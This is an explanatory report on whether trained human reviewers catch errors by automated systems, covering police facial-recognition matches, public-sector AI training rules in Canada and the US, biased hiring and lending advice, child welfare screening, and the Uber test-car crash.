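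Raees and Papangelis list several other changes that improved reliance in the studies they reviewed, including second opinions and "cognitive forcing" (designing the interface so that people have to think before they accept an answer). They list showing users how uncertain the AI was as having no effect, but in the last of the Pakistani trials, a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy and a coloured confidence light together raised scores. Raees and Papangelis's table of common interventions has no separate entry for user training.

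Even if checking took no effort, it would not stop every error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, 6 had not looked up all the readings they needed. The other 5 had looked at everything and accepted the diagnosis anyway. The researchers asked each student afterwards what the readings showed, and the answers suggest that 4 of those 5 had looked at the readings without properly taking them in. A log of their clicks would still have recorded all the necessary checks. Trainers could ask a similar question after a practice case, requiring the hiring manager to say what the applicant actually answered and where the transcript differs. The experiment did not test this as a teaching method.

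## Police facial recognition: trained reviewers of possible matches

When a security camera films a thief whom nobody recognises, police can search for the face among photographs of known people. Software finds photographs of people who look like the thief, and a reviewer decides whether any of them is the thief. If the reviewer picks the wrong person, police may arrest an innocent person.

### A list of lookalikes

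The software turns the photograph of the unknown person, called the probe image, into a numerical description of the face. It compares this with the faces in a database, such as arrest photos or driving licences, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then produces a list of candidates, usually in order of score. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, stresses in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) that the real suspect may be anywhere on this list or not on it at all.

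The reviewer's job is harder than comparing two photographs picked at random, because the software picks even the wrong candidates for their resemblance to the suspect. A larger database contains more lookalikes. In 2019, Michigan's state police had 49 million photos to search, according to the blog Ride the Lightning. If one photo in a million showed a stranger who could pass for the suspect in a blurry image, the database would contain 49 such photos. If the database has no photo of the suspect, every candidate is wrong and the reviewer has to reject them all.

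Better software doesn't remove this difficulty. It ranks the real suspect first more often, but it also finds closer lookalikes when the suspect isn't in the database.

A reviewer's mistake can also contaminate later evidence. The ACLU wrote its brief in support of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a crime she did not commit. After a search produced her name, the police showed the complaining witness her photo along with five others. The software had picked Woodruff because she resembled the suspect, while an officer had picked the other five by hand, so the ACLU argues that she was bound to look most like the suspect. The witness chose Woodruff. This identification appeared to be separate evidence against her, but it mostly repeated the search result.

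### Sixty thousand searches before training was required

US federal agencies long let their staff run facial recognition searches without training in the technology. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, covers seven agencies' use of four commercial and nonprofit search services from October 2019 to March 2022. Six of the agencies reported about 63,000 searches and ran about 60,000 of them before requiring training. The true total is higher, because the FBI could not account for all its searches and Customs and Border Protection had no figures.

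Only Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) introduced a training requirement during that period, in March 2021. Over the next 13 months, 106 of its staff ran 2,689 searches on Clearview AI, a service with more than 30 billion images from public websites. Fifteen had not finished the required training before they searched. They ran 569 of the searches, an average of 38 each, compared with 23 for trained staff. Staff who had completed mandatory training ran only about 2,100 of the 63,000 searches, or 3 percent.

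At the FBI, 10 of the 196 staff who had accessed Clearview AI had taken facial recognition training. Officials had told the FBI's AI Ethics Council that staff in one unit were required to take the training, but the FBI only recommended it. GAO found that the council had judged the unit's use of Clearview AI ethical partly because of the stated requirement.

The courses themselves had little in common.

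| Agency | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| HSI | About 3.5 hours, plus 1 hour | Policy, privacy, the technology's limits and poor probe images, then how to run and record a search |
| Marshals Service | About 4 hours, with an annual refresher | Clearview AI's own course on using the service and interpreting its results, with example searches |
| FBI | 24 hours | Interpreting results, comparing features such as ears, eyes and mouths, and the effects of ageing |

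HSI's one-hour course teaches staff to operate the system. The FBI's course comes closest to teaching staff to detect a wrong match, but hardly anyone took it. GAO checked who had completed training but did not measure whether they made fewer mistakes afterwards.

The Marshals Service also cut the number of active Clearview AI accounts from 103 to three. Everyone else must now request searches from one of the three trained account holders. This may well achieve more than sending 103 people on a four-hour course, since an agency can select, supervise and test three people, and they get more practice. At three other agencies, headquarters did not know that staff were using free trial accounts, so it could not have required them to take training. The agencies told those staff to stop using the accounts.

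The agencies have since carried out all of GAO's recommendations on training. The FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023. HSI introduced a process in June 2024 that limits accounts to trained staff, with a yearly check. CBP let its two services expire and now has a required course for staff who plan to use any such service. GAO still lists three of its ten recommendations as open, all on privacy. GAO closes a training recommendation once the agency has a rule or process in place, so these closures are not evidence that reviewers have become more accurate.

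### Courses, practice and talent

Michigan State Police's *FR Frequently Asked Questions* says that the force evaluates human performance by training, experience and the results of competency and proficiency tests. Research on face comparison gives good reason to treat these separately, because people with training or experience do not always do well on such tests.

*Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?* (Towler et al., 2019) tested courses of the kind that professionals take and found little or no benefit from the short ones. Experience alone does not seem to help much either. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White et al., 2014) found no relationship between officers' accuracy and their years of service.

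A second study by White and colleagues, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), is more relevant to police work because it used candidate lists from real software. Passport officers who reviewed such lists in their daily work did about as well as untrained students. Specialist facial examiners did clearly better than both.

Mentoring is a plausible explanation for the examiners' advantage over the passport officers. Both groups had practice, but examiners typically learn over a long period from experienced colleagues who discuss their comparisons with them, while a passport officer who accepts the wrong face will usually never find out. Selection could also explain the advantage, since employers choose examiners, and people who are good with faces may be more likely to seek the job and stay in it.

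Natural ability matters. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) included people with an exceptional talent for recognising faces but no professional training in comparing them. Like the forensic examiners, they did much better than students. Accuracy varied widely within each group, so a job title is a weak guide to how well a particular person will do.

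To separate the effect of mentoring from that of talent, researchers would have to assign beginners to mentoring at random and test them months or years later. Without waiting for such a study, a police force can test each reviewer on lists of possible matches where the correct answer is known, including lists without the suspect, and give the work to those who do well.

Short courses may still be useful for teaching detectives to recognize unsuitable images, which is easier than comparing faces. A detective can learn in a few hours that a search is unreliable when the image is dark or blurry or the face is turned away from the camera, though the detectives in the next case apparently never learned this.

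### How six people let a wrong match through

According to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020 was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false facial recognition match. A man in a baseball cap had stolen five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit in October 2018, and police arrested Williams for the theft outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters. WITF's *The computer got it wrong* (2020) reported that police held him for 30 hours and that a prosecutor later dropped the charges.

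The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives the fullest account, and it presents Williams's side of his lawsuit against Detroit. The city settled without admitting liability.

The store's camera never got a clear view of the thief. A Detroit detective requested a search using a still from the video in which the face was dark, turned away and partly hidden by the cap. The Michigan State Police ran the search and sent back Williams's name, based on the photo from an expired driving licence. The state also had a newer licence photo of him, and its absence from the likely matches should have made people suspicious. The state police warned in capital letters in their report that the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest, but they left out the similarity score and the other candidates, and Detroit's police did not ask for them.

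| Who could have stopped the error | What went wrong, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| The state police examiner | Returned Williams as a lead from a very poor image |
| A second reviewer in Detroit | Never looked, although new procedures required peer review from April 2019 |
| The detective in charge from May 2019 | Called the lead a "hit" and did not check where Williams had been |
| The store's security contractor | Picked Williams from six photos, but had seen the thief only on video and knew there was a match |
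| The supervisor | Approved the warrant request, but worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience |
| The magistrate | Issued the warrant without seeing the video or learning that the contractor was not an eyewitness |

Better training might have helped the detective, who, according to the complaint, had received none in detective work or in how facial recognition works. Training might also have led his colleague to reject the still before anyone ran a search. But it could not have helped the magistrate, who lacked the information needed to detect the error. The supervisor had the authority to stop the request but lacked the background to judge it.

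The contractor's choice was the most misleading of these checks because it looked like independent confirmation. She compared the six photos with a still from the same video while two detectives stood next to her, one of whom had told her about the match. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the detective failed to get any store employees to view the photos. He could also have asked Williams where he was at the time of the theft, when Williams was driving home from work, outside Detroit.

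In September 2019, Detroit banned facial recognition searches for non-violent thefts, but the police did not apply the ban to Williams's case and arrested him almost four months later.

### What Detroit now has to teach

The settlement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), and the court can enforce it until June 2028. Its terms require new detectives to learn how the technology works, which features of a probe image make it unreliable, and why a result is not enough to identify anyone. Sworn officers must receive yearly training on the department's rules for facial recognition and line-ups.

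Detectives in precinct units that use the technology, or their supervisors, need a further course, which the department had to give to current staff within a year. A trained examiner has to teach it. The course covers

- which databases the system searches and how it identifies possible matches,
- how an examiner then compares the faces,
- how to read the report on a lead, and
- research showing that the technology is less accurate for people with darker skin.

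These terms mainly prepare detectives to treat a lead with caution, which may be enough, since that is the main thing detectives need to learn. The examiners who choose the lead have to tell lookalikes apart, which is much harder to teach. The terms do not include a course in face comparison for examiners, a minimum number of training hours, or a test of anyone's accuracy.

The settlement includes rules that do not depend on detectives remembering the course. Police may not arrest anyone without reliable evidence beyond the lead and a line-up. They also need reliable evidence beyond the lead before they put the person in a photo line-up, and may not use the photo that the search produced in that line-up. The report on a lead must describe any flaws in the probe image and state how many other photos of the person are in the database, with their dates. In Williams's case, this would have drawn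 attention to the newer licence photo. Two senior officers must approve an arrest or warrant request in writing.

These measures resemble the protective measures in the risk control hierarchy. They can prevent a wrongful arrest even if the examiner picks the wrong face and the detective believes the match. They still depend on people following them, so the settlement also makes violating the facial recognition policy grounds for dismissal.

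Detroit also requires a second examiner and a supervisor to sign off on each lead. The settlement does not require the second examiner to work without knowing the first one's choice. This is odd, because its rules for line-ups guard carefully against this kind of influence. The officer who shows the photos must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness that the police used facial recognition.

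### The two-person rule in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies on a second reviewer. Article 14(5), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, applies to systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, typically at a distance. The Act's definitions cover searches after the event, like the one in Detroit. Nobody may act on an identification from such a system until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

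Police forces may be exempt from this rule, which does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception could let a small force searching for a kidnapped child at night act without waiting for a second reviewer. But it is not limited to emergencies, so a national legislature could try to exempt routine searches as well. An exempt force would still have the general duty to assign a competent overseer.

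The Act does not define "separately". On a weak reading, two people sign one after the other, and the second can see what the first decided. On a stronger reading, each must decide without knowing the other's decision. The stronger reading gives the word more meaning, since the article already requires two people. But it would be hard to enforce from the logs alone, because Article 12 requires them to identify who verified a result, but not to record what each person had seen beforehand.

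The draft European standard on oversight may settle whether the second reviewer must be kept unaware of the first decision and whether reviewers must pass an accuracy test. The contents list from DIN includes clauses on "manual reviewer independence mechanisms", reviewers' competency, and technical means of preventing identifications that nobody has reviewed, but the titles alone don't answer either question. Defence lawyers already have reason to ask about reviewers' expertise and independence. Slides from Courthouse Libraries BC, a Canadian legal library service, list both whether the reviewer was a professional and whether the verifier was "blind" to the first decision.

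### How much does a second reviewer add?

Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 20 percent of the false matches that the software proposes. If a second reviewer is equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 4 percent of the false matches (0.2 × 0.2). Requiring both to agree would then stop 96 percent of false matches instead of 80 percent.

Without independence, the calculation changes. Let m be the share of false matches that the first reviewer accepts, and let r be the share *of those* that the second also accepts. The share that gets past both is

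m × r

If the second reviewer knows that a colleague has accepted the match, r may be far higher than 20 percent. If r is 80 percent, 16 percent of false matches get through, and the second reviewer stops only 4 more in every 100 false matches. Seeing the software's score can also raise r, because a high score may sway both reviewers toward accepting the match.

Keeping the reviewers apart does not make their mistakes fully independent, since some lookalikes would fool almost anyone. Suppose half of the false matches are easy, and each reviewer accepts 5 percent of them, while the other half are hard, and each accepts 35 percent. Each reviewer still accepts 20 percent on average. The two reviewers both accept the same match in 0.25 percent of easy cases and 12.25 percent of hard ones, or about 6 percent overall. This is higher than the 4 percent expected if their mistakes were fully independent,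 but much lower than 16 percent.

A second reviewer also rejects some correct matches. The following table assumes that the software proposes 1,000 matches, half of them correct, and that each reviewer working alone rejects 10 percent of the correct ones. In the last row, the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's decision and rejects only 2 percent of the correct matches that the first accepted.

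| | False matches accepted | Correct matches accepted | Share of leads that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| Two independent reviewers | 20 | 405 | 5% |
| Second reviewer usually follows the first | 80 | 441 | 15% |

With independent review, the police get 45 fewer correct leads, and 80 fewer people are wrongly named as leads. Whether that is a good trade depends on how detectives use a lead. A false lead mostly wastes time if they treat it as a reason to look for other evidence, but it can put someone in jail if they treat it as an identification, as in Williams's case.

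The result also depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time of the arrest, said the technology would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if police used it by itself. His figure was an impression rather than a measurement, but if it was right, 96 of every 100 proposed matches would be false. One reviewer would accept about 19 of these along with 4 correct ones. Two independent reviewers would both accept about 4 false matches and 3 correct ones, so more than half of the leads would still be false. At that error rate, even good reviewers cannot replace the rule that an arrest needs other evidence.

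A police force can make the second review more independent with little extra effort by giving the second reviewer the probe image and the whole candidate list in random order, without the scores or the first reviewer's choice. If the suspect is not on the list, a wrong match would then get through only if both reviewers picked the same face.

### Combining examiners with software

The same reasoning gives the best argument for trained review. Phillips and colleagues found that the combined ratings of a forensic examiner and the best algorithm were more accurate than either alone, or than the combined ratings of two examiners. Software and people tend to make different mistakes, so each can make up for some of the other's.

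The researchers combined ratings that the examiners and the algorithms had made separately, and the examiners compared pairs of faces instead of choosing from a list. Police usually have software select candidates, then ask a person to judge them. The software selects faces that resemble the one being searched, and the reviewer may know which candidate it ranks highest. To follow the experiment more closely, a force could have a skilled examiner rate each candidate before seeing any of the software's scores, then combine the ratings and scores using a rule it has tested on cases with known answers.

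This works only if the image contains enough detail for the examiner or the software to use. The still from the Shinola store lacked that detail. Under Detroit's current rules, an examiner has to reject a request if the probe image is unsuitable.

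## Public officials, recruiters and lenders: training rules and whether human review corrects biased advice

Detroit must train its detectives under a lawsuit settlement. Canada and the United States have general rules requiring federal agencies to train staff who use AI in important decisions, such as those about benefits, immigration or government jobs. Neither country's rules specify how many wrong recommendations a trained official should be able to catch. The evidence from experiments and records of real decisions is mixed on whether officials, recruiters and lenders correct biased advice.

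### Canada: training by impact level

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems used in administrative decisions, those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems that only support such decisions, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having an official make the final decision.

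The training staff must receive depends on the system's impact level, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). Departments determine the level with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures that reduce them, worth up to 77. A system with up to 25 percent of the risk points is at Level I, and each higher level covers the next 25 percent.

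Suppose a system that screens benefit claims scores 90 risk points, or 53 percent, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the points for risk-reducing measures, the tool takes 15 percent off the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45 percent, and the system drops to Level II. These measures cover consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. They may well make the system safer, but a department can use them to reduce its training duties without helping its staff notice a wrong recommendation.

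The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. A department that has never looked into a risk can therefore get a lower level, and have less training to provide, than one that looked and found a problem.

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out the training for each level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed a different scheme.

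| Impact level | 2023 version | Proposal of November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | Training for each role on how to use and explain the system, at a high level |
| II | Documentation on the system's design and functions | Same as Level I |
| III | Documentation, and staff must complete training courses | Training for each role that includes technical aspects, repeated over time |
| IV | Documentation, recurring courses, and a way to verify that staff have completed them | Same as Level III |

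Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the key improvements as greater transparency, stronger accountability of senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with other policies, but does not mention training. The guide to the assessment tool, last modified in May 2026, cites section numbers that match neither the 2023 version nor the proposal. The adopted text therefore differs from the proposal at least in part, and its training duties may differ too.

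The proposal would help most at the lower levels. Under the 2023 version, a department could give the users of a Level II system only a document. But the proposal leaves out the requirement to verify that staff have completed their courses. That was the only evidence of training the 2023 version required, and it applied only at Level IV. Neither text requires a test of what staff have learned.

The proposal would also make departments record each time a person overrides the system and use these records to find and correct problems, which could produce better evidence than an attendance list. If officials overrode 3 of 10,000 recommendations from a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time, departments could tell from the records that officials had missed nearly all of the 500 errors. A record of 500 overrides would be much less informative, because officials could have overridden incorrect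 recommendations, correct ones, or a mixture.

The Treasury Board Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees whether departments comply. There seems to be no published audit of whether they have met the directive's training duties. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) is an audit under that province's own AI directive. It found that a ministry had not addressed gaps in a vendor's test reports for an identity-checking service that uses facial recognition. That finding is about testing a system and doesn't show whether staff can oversee one.

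### The United States: training and assessment

Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), set the rules for US federal agencies. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run.

The training duty applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Under the memorandum, many uses are presumed high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs, deciding on benefits and identifying criminal suspects. As in the AI Act, a system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

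However, an agency can rebut the presumption by documenting that the output is not a principal basis for the decision. A benefits office might argue that its caseworkers read the whole file and treat the score as one factor among many. If the caseworkers in fact mostly follow the score, the office will have avoided the training duty even though its staff badly need training.

The memorandum requires agencies to give operators "sufficient and periodic" training so that they can interpret the AI's output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it. The memorandum does not list topics to cover, such as automation bias, or set minimum hours. Each agency decides how often to repeat the training.

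Agencies must also provide "assessment", which is more than either Canadian text requires. The memorandum doesn't specify what operators must show or what counts as a pass. An agency could quiz operators on the manual or test them with planted errors, but only the second would measure whether they can detect errors.

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document that they had put the memorandum's minimum practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. Several exceptions apply:

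- The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The waiver needs yearly certification, and the agency must publish a summary.
- Small, short pilot programs are exempt, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable.
- The practices do not bind the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

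Agencies do not have to publish how their operators performed in assessments, and OMB can ask for documentation but does not have to test anyone. As in Canada, there seems to be no published audit of whether operators have the required training. A person harmed by an untrained operator cannot rely on the memorandum itself, because it creates no rights for the public.

### Recruiters and lenders who followed unfair advice

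The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals correct discriminatory AI advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a "generic" AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair.

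The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but their own biases still affected the outcome.

A simple model shows how equal trust in both systems can produce this pattern. Let a be the share of cases in which reviewers follow the AI. Let G be the gap between the rates at which the AI recommends equally qualified men and women, and let H be the gap when reviewers decide for themselves. If reviewers follow good and bad advice equally often, the final gap is

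aG + (1 − a)H

Suppose reviewers follow the AI in 70 percent of cases, the discriminatory AI favours men by 20 percentage points, and the reviewers' own decisions favour men by 10. The final gap is then 17 points, compared with 10 without any AI. With a fair AI, whose gap is zero, the final gap is 3 points, all of which comes from the reviewers.

In this example, review reduces the discriminatory AI's gap from 20 points to 17, but only because the reviewers are less biased than the AI, not because they detect its bias. A course that removed all of the reviewers' own bias would reduce the gap to 14 points, while replacing the AI with a fair one would reduce it to 3. This is the reason for putting design before training. But if the AI were mildly biased and the reviewers strongly biased, training could reduce the gap more than a better system would.

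Reviewers might miss discrimination partly because it rarely shows in a single case. A recruiter can tell that a transcript is garbled, but a recommendation to hire a qualified man over an equally qualified woman looks reasonable by itself. The pattern appears only over many decisions. Suppose the AI recommends 60 percent of qualified men and 40 percent of qualified women. Out of ten of each, it would recommend six men and four women on average. A fair system that recommended half of each group would, by chance, recommend at least two more men than women about one time in four. With 100 men and 100 women, a fair system would recommend at least 20 more men than women only about three times in 1,000.

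Someone who sees the totals is therefore much more likely to find discrimination than the recruiter is. Gaube and colleagues give this job to systemic overseers. Recruiters trained to recognise discrimination still mostly cannot see it if their employer never shows them these totals.

The researchers also interviewed some of the participants, who said they put their company's interests before fairness. The interviews showed that professionals need guidance on when to override a recommendation. A recruiter might notice a possible bias but think the employer wants the candidate the AI recommended. That recruiter needs the employer to say that fairness is part of the job and that overriding the AI for this reason is allowed, rather than more training in detecting bias.

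The experiment compared kinds of AI advice rather than kinds of training, so a course on discrimination might still have helped. But it shows that working in recruitment or lending is not enough by itself to correct biased advice, which matters to employers who will have to appoint competent overseers under the AI Act.

### Advice that matches a stereotype

Reviewers can also make a fair system's results unfair by following its advice more readily about some people than about others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence" in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, which reports three experiments in the Netherlands.

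Participants decided which of three teachers at a fictional school should not have their contract renewed. They saw predictions of how well the teachers would perform, and other information that gave them reason to doubt the prediction. Some learned that an algorithm had made the predictions, and others that a human expert had.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
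|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no evidence of automation bias. Their test is narrower than those in the studies of radiologists and doctors, because it measures whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a person. It would find no automation bias even if 60 percent of participants followed a doubtful prediction from the algorithm, as long as 60 percent also followed it when it came from a person. The experiments are good evidence that people did not give the algorithm special authority, but they are not evidence that people resist bad advice.

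In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a negative prediction if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority. This tendency can lead to unequal outcomes even when the system is fair. Suppose a fair system flags 20 percent of the people in each of two groups for a fraud investigation, and officials investigate only people it flags. If they follow 70 percent of the flags for the minority and 50 percent for the majority, they investigate 14 percent of the minority and 10 percent of the majority. An audit of the software alone would find no difference between the groups. The officials would also seem to be exercising independent judgement, since they reject many of the flags.

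The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, using an algorithm that had discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms.

If the researchers are right, awareness can change how officials treat advice, and a good course might do the same without a national scandal. But they did not run the experiment with civil servants before the scandal. Civil servants may instead never have had this tendency, or they may have realised what the experiment was about and answered carefully. It is also unclear how long the effect of a scandal lasts. Someone who joins the civil service ten years later will know about it only if a colleague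 or trainer mentions it.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that policymakers rely on human reviewers without checking whether people can do the job. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found three main approaches: restricting decisions made solely by a machine, requiring that a person be free to override it, and requiring that the person's involvement be "meaningful". Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV relies on the same assumption, that a person who can intervene will do so when it matters.

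Green first argues that the evidence contradicts this assumption. People often follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse or introduce their own biases. Explanations and formal authority do not reliably solve the problem. If this is true, a policy can put a person in charge of every decision without improving the decisions.

His second argument is that when a government adopts such a policy anyway, the promise of oversight helps agencies justify flawed algorithms that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. An agency can answer criticism by pointing out that the algorithm only advises and an official decides.

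In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. COMPAS is commercial software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court barred judges from letting the score determine the sentence and required that they receive written warnings about its limitations. The court thus relied on judges to give the score the right weight, but judges cannot tell from such a warning how far to adjust a particular score, or in which direction.

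Oversight policies can also shift the blame for errors, according to Green. The file carries the name and signature of the caseworker who approved a wrong recommendation. The vendor can say that its product was only meant to assist, and the agency can say that the caseworker should have known better. Both explanations omit the agency's role in choosing the product, setting the caseload and deciding how much training to provide.

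Green's first argument is convincing as a claim about the burden of proof, because results vary so much between tasks, systems and people that an agency cannot assume its own staff will oversee an algorithm successfully. The argument is too strong if it means that people can never do so. Very experienced radiologists resisted nearly half of the wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, and students who had seen an aid fail once rarely followed its next wrong diagnosis. Green's second argument is harder to test, because doing so requires knowing whether agencies would have rejected a flawed system if they had been unable to promise human review.

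### Justify the system, then test the oversight

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it would need empirical evidence that the oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

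The Canadian and American rules contain parts of this proposal:

| Green's condition | Canada, 2023 version | United States, M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| A justification for using the system | Published impact assessment before launch | Impact assessment before deployment, including the expected benefit |
| Evidence that the planned oversight works | Not specifically required | Not specifically required, though testing must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
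| Outside review and approval | Published expert review from Level II, Treasury Board approval at Level IV | Review by someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system, and a signature from the official who accepts the risk |

The middle row shows the main gap. A US agency could meet Green's condition by including operators in the testing that M-25-21 already requires. For example, a benefits office could test caseworkers with the system, caseworkers without it, and the system alone on old claims with known outcomes. If caseworkers with the system did no better than the system alone, the office could not justify the system by saying that caseworkers will catch its mistakes.

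Such tests take time and money, and some agencies have hundreds of uses for AI. Delay can also harm applicants, because the existing procedure may be slower and more biased. These problems justify requiring less evidence for systems with little impact, but they are a weak reason to skip the test for a system that decides whether a family loses its income. An agency confident in the new system should also be willing to compare it with the old procedure.

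Public approval is separate from testing, because an elected council could approve a popular system whose oversight fails or reject one that works well. Green includes public approval because some uses of algorithms raise questions of values that an experiment cannot settle, such as whether a government should predict which parents will harm their children.

### What staff know and the system does not

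The best reply to Green is that an official may have information that the algorithm lacks. In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, however accurate it has been, because past data can't include the accident. A rule that removes officials' discretion also prevents them from making this kind of correction.

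Child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence that this happens in practice. When someone phones the county's hotline to report that a child may be in danger, a worker decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, a tool has used government records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The worker also hears what the caller says happened, which the score does not take into account.

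A technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores for some calls. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Workers' decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

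This study avoids several weaknesses of the laboratory experiments. The errors came from a real fault, and the workers were considering real families with their usual information available. That information can raise the catch rate without raising the false override rate, because it gives workers a reason to doubt a particular score.

A later study of the same county suggests that workers can also correct for a pattern of racial disparity in an algorithm's recommendations. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions. The gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children would have been 20 percent if it had followed the algorithm alone, but was 9 percent with the workers' decisions. In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's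 whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations.

Neither study shows that the workers caught most errors, since workers who were less likely to follow wrong scores may still have followed many of them. A smaller racial gap also does not prove that decisions improved, because nobody knows how many of the uninvestigated children were in danger, and Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were less clear than those on disparity. The miscalculated scores may have been unusually easy to doubt, since workers could check family records and notice that a score did not fit. A flaw that affects every score in the same way would not stand out like this.

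The Allegheny workers and the German and Italian professionals may have behaved so differently because the workers had more information. Someone who sees only the file that the AI has already processed can disagree with it only by weighing the same facts differently, and an algorithm is often better at weighing them. Agencies can decide where oversight is worth paying for by asking what the official will know that the system does not. If the official will know nothing more, another hour of training is unlikely to help much.

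It also complicates Green's proposal to test oversight before use. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the Allegheny workers only because the tool was already in use and happened to fail. A test using written summaries of old cases would have left out the phone call and might have suggested that workers add nothing to the score. A fair test would have to include recordings of the calls and give workers no more time per call than they have on an ordinary shift.

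## Two accidents in which the operator was the safeguard: the Uber test car and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Allegheny workers could doubt a wrong score because they had heard the caller. The operator of a self-driving test car can check the software even more directly, because she can see the road. That check failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road.

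The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB determines probable causes and recommends remedies, but does not assign blame.

### Three weeks of training

Uber's training lasted at least three weeks, far longer than any of the courses in the experiments on doctors. Trainees learned the company's rules, the limits of the software, and how to sit with their hands hovering over the wheel and one foot over the brake. On a closed course, they practised with motorised dummy pedestrians, some of which crossed away from a crosswalk. After passing a written test and a driving test, they drove on public roads with a mentor.

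The operator in Tempe had completed all this training and later refresher classes. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, had no reprimands, and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out her driving experience, her knowledge of the system, fatigue, and drugs as factors in the crash.

### What the software detected, and when

Uber taught its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but it had not designed the software to account for them. The software sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and predicted its path from its earlier positions and from where objects of that class usually go. If the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian but kept changing her class, and after each change it treated her as a new object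 that was standing still or, near the end, as a bicycle in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects a "vehicle", not in the car's path | Looking down |
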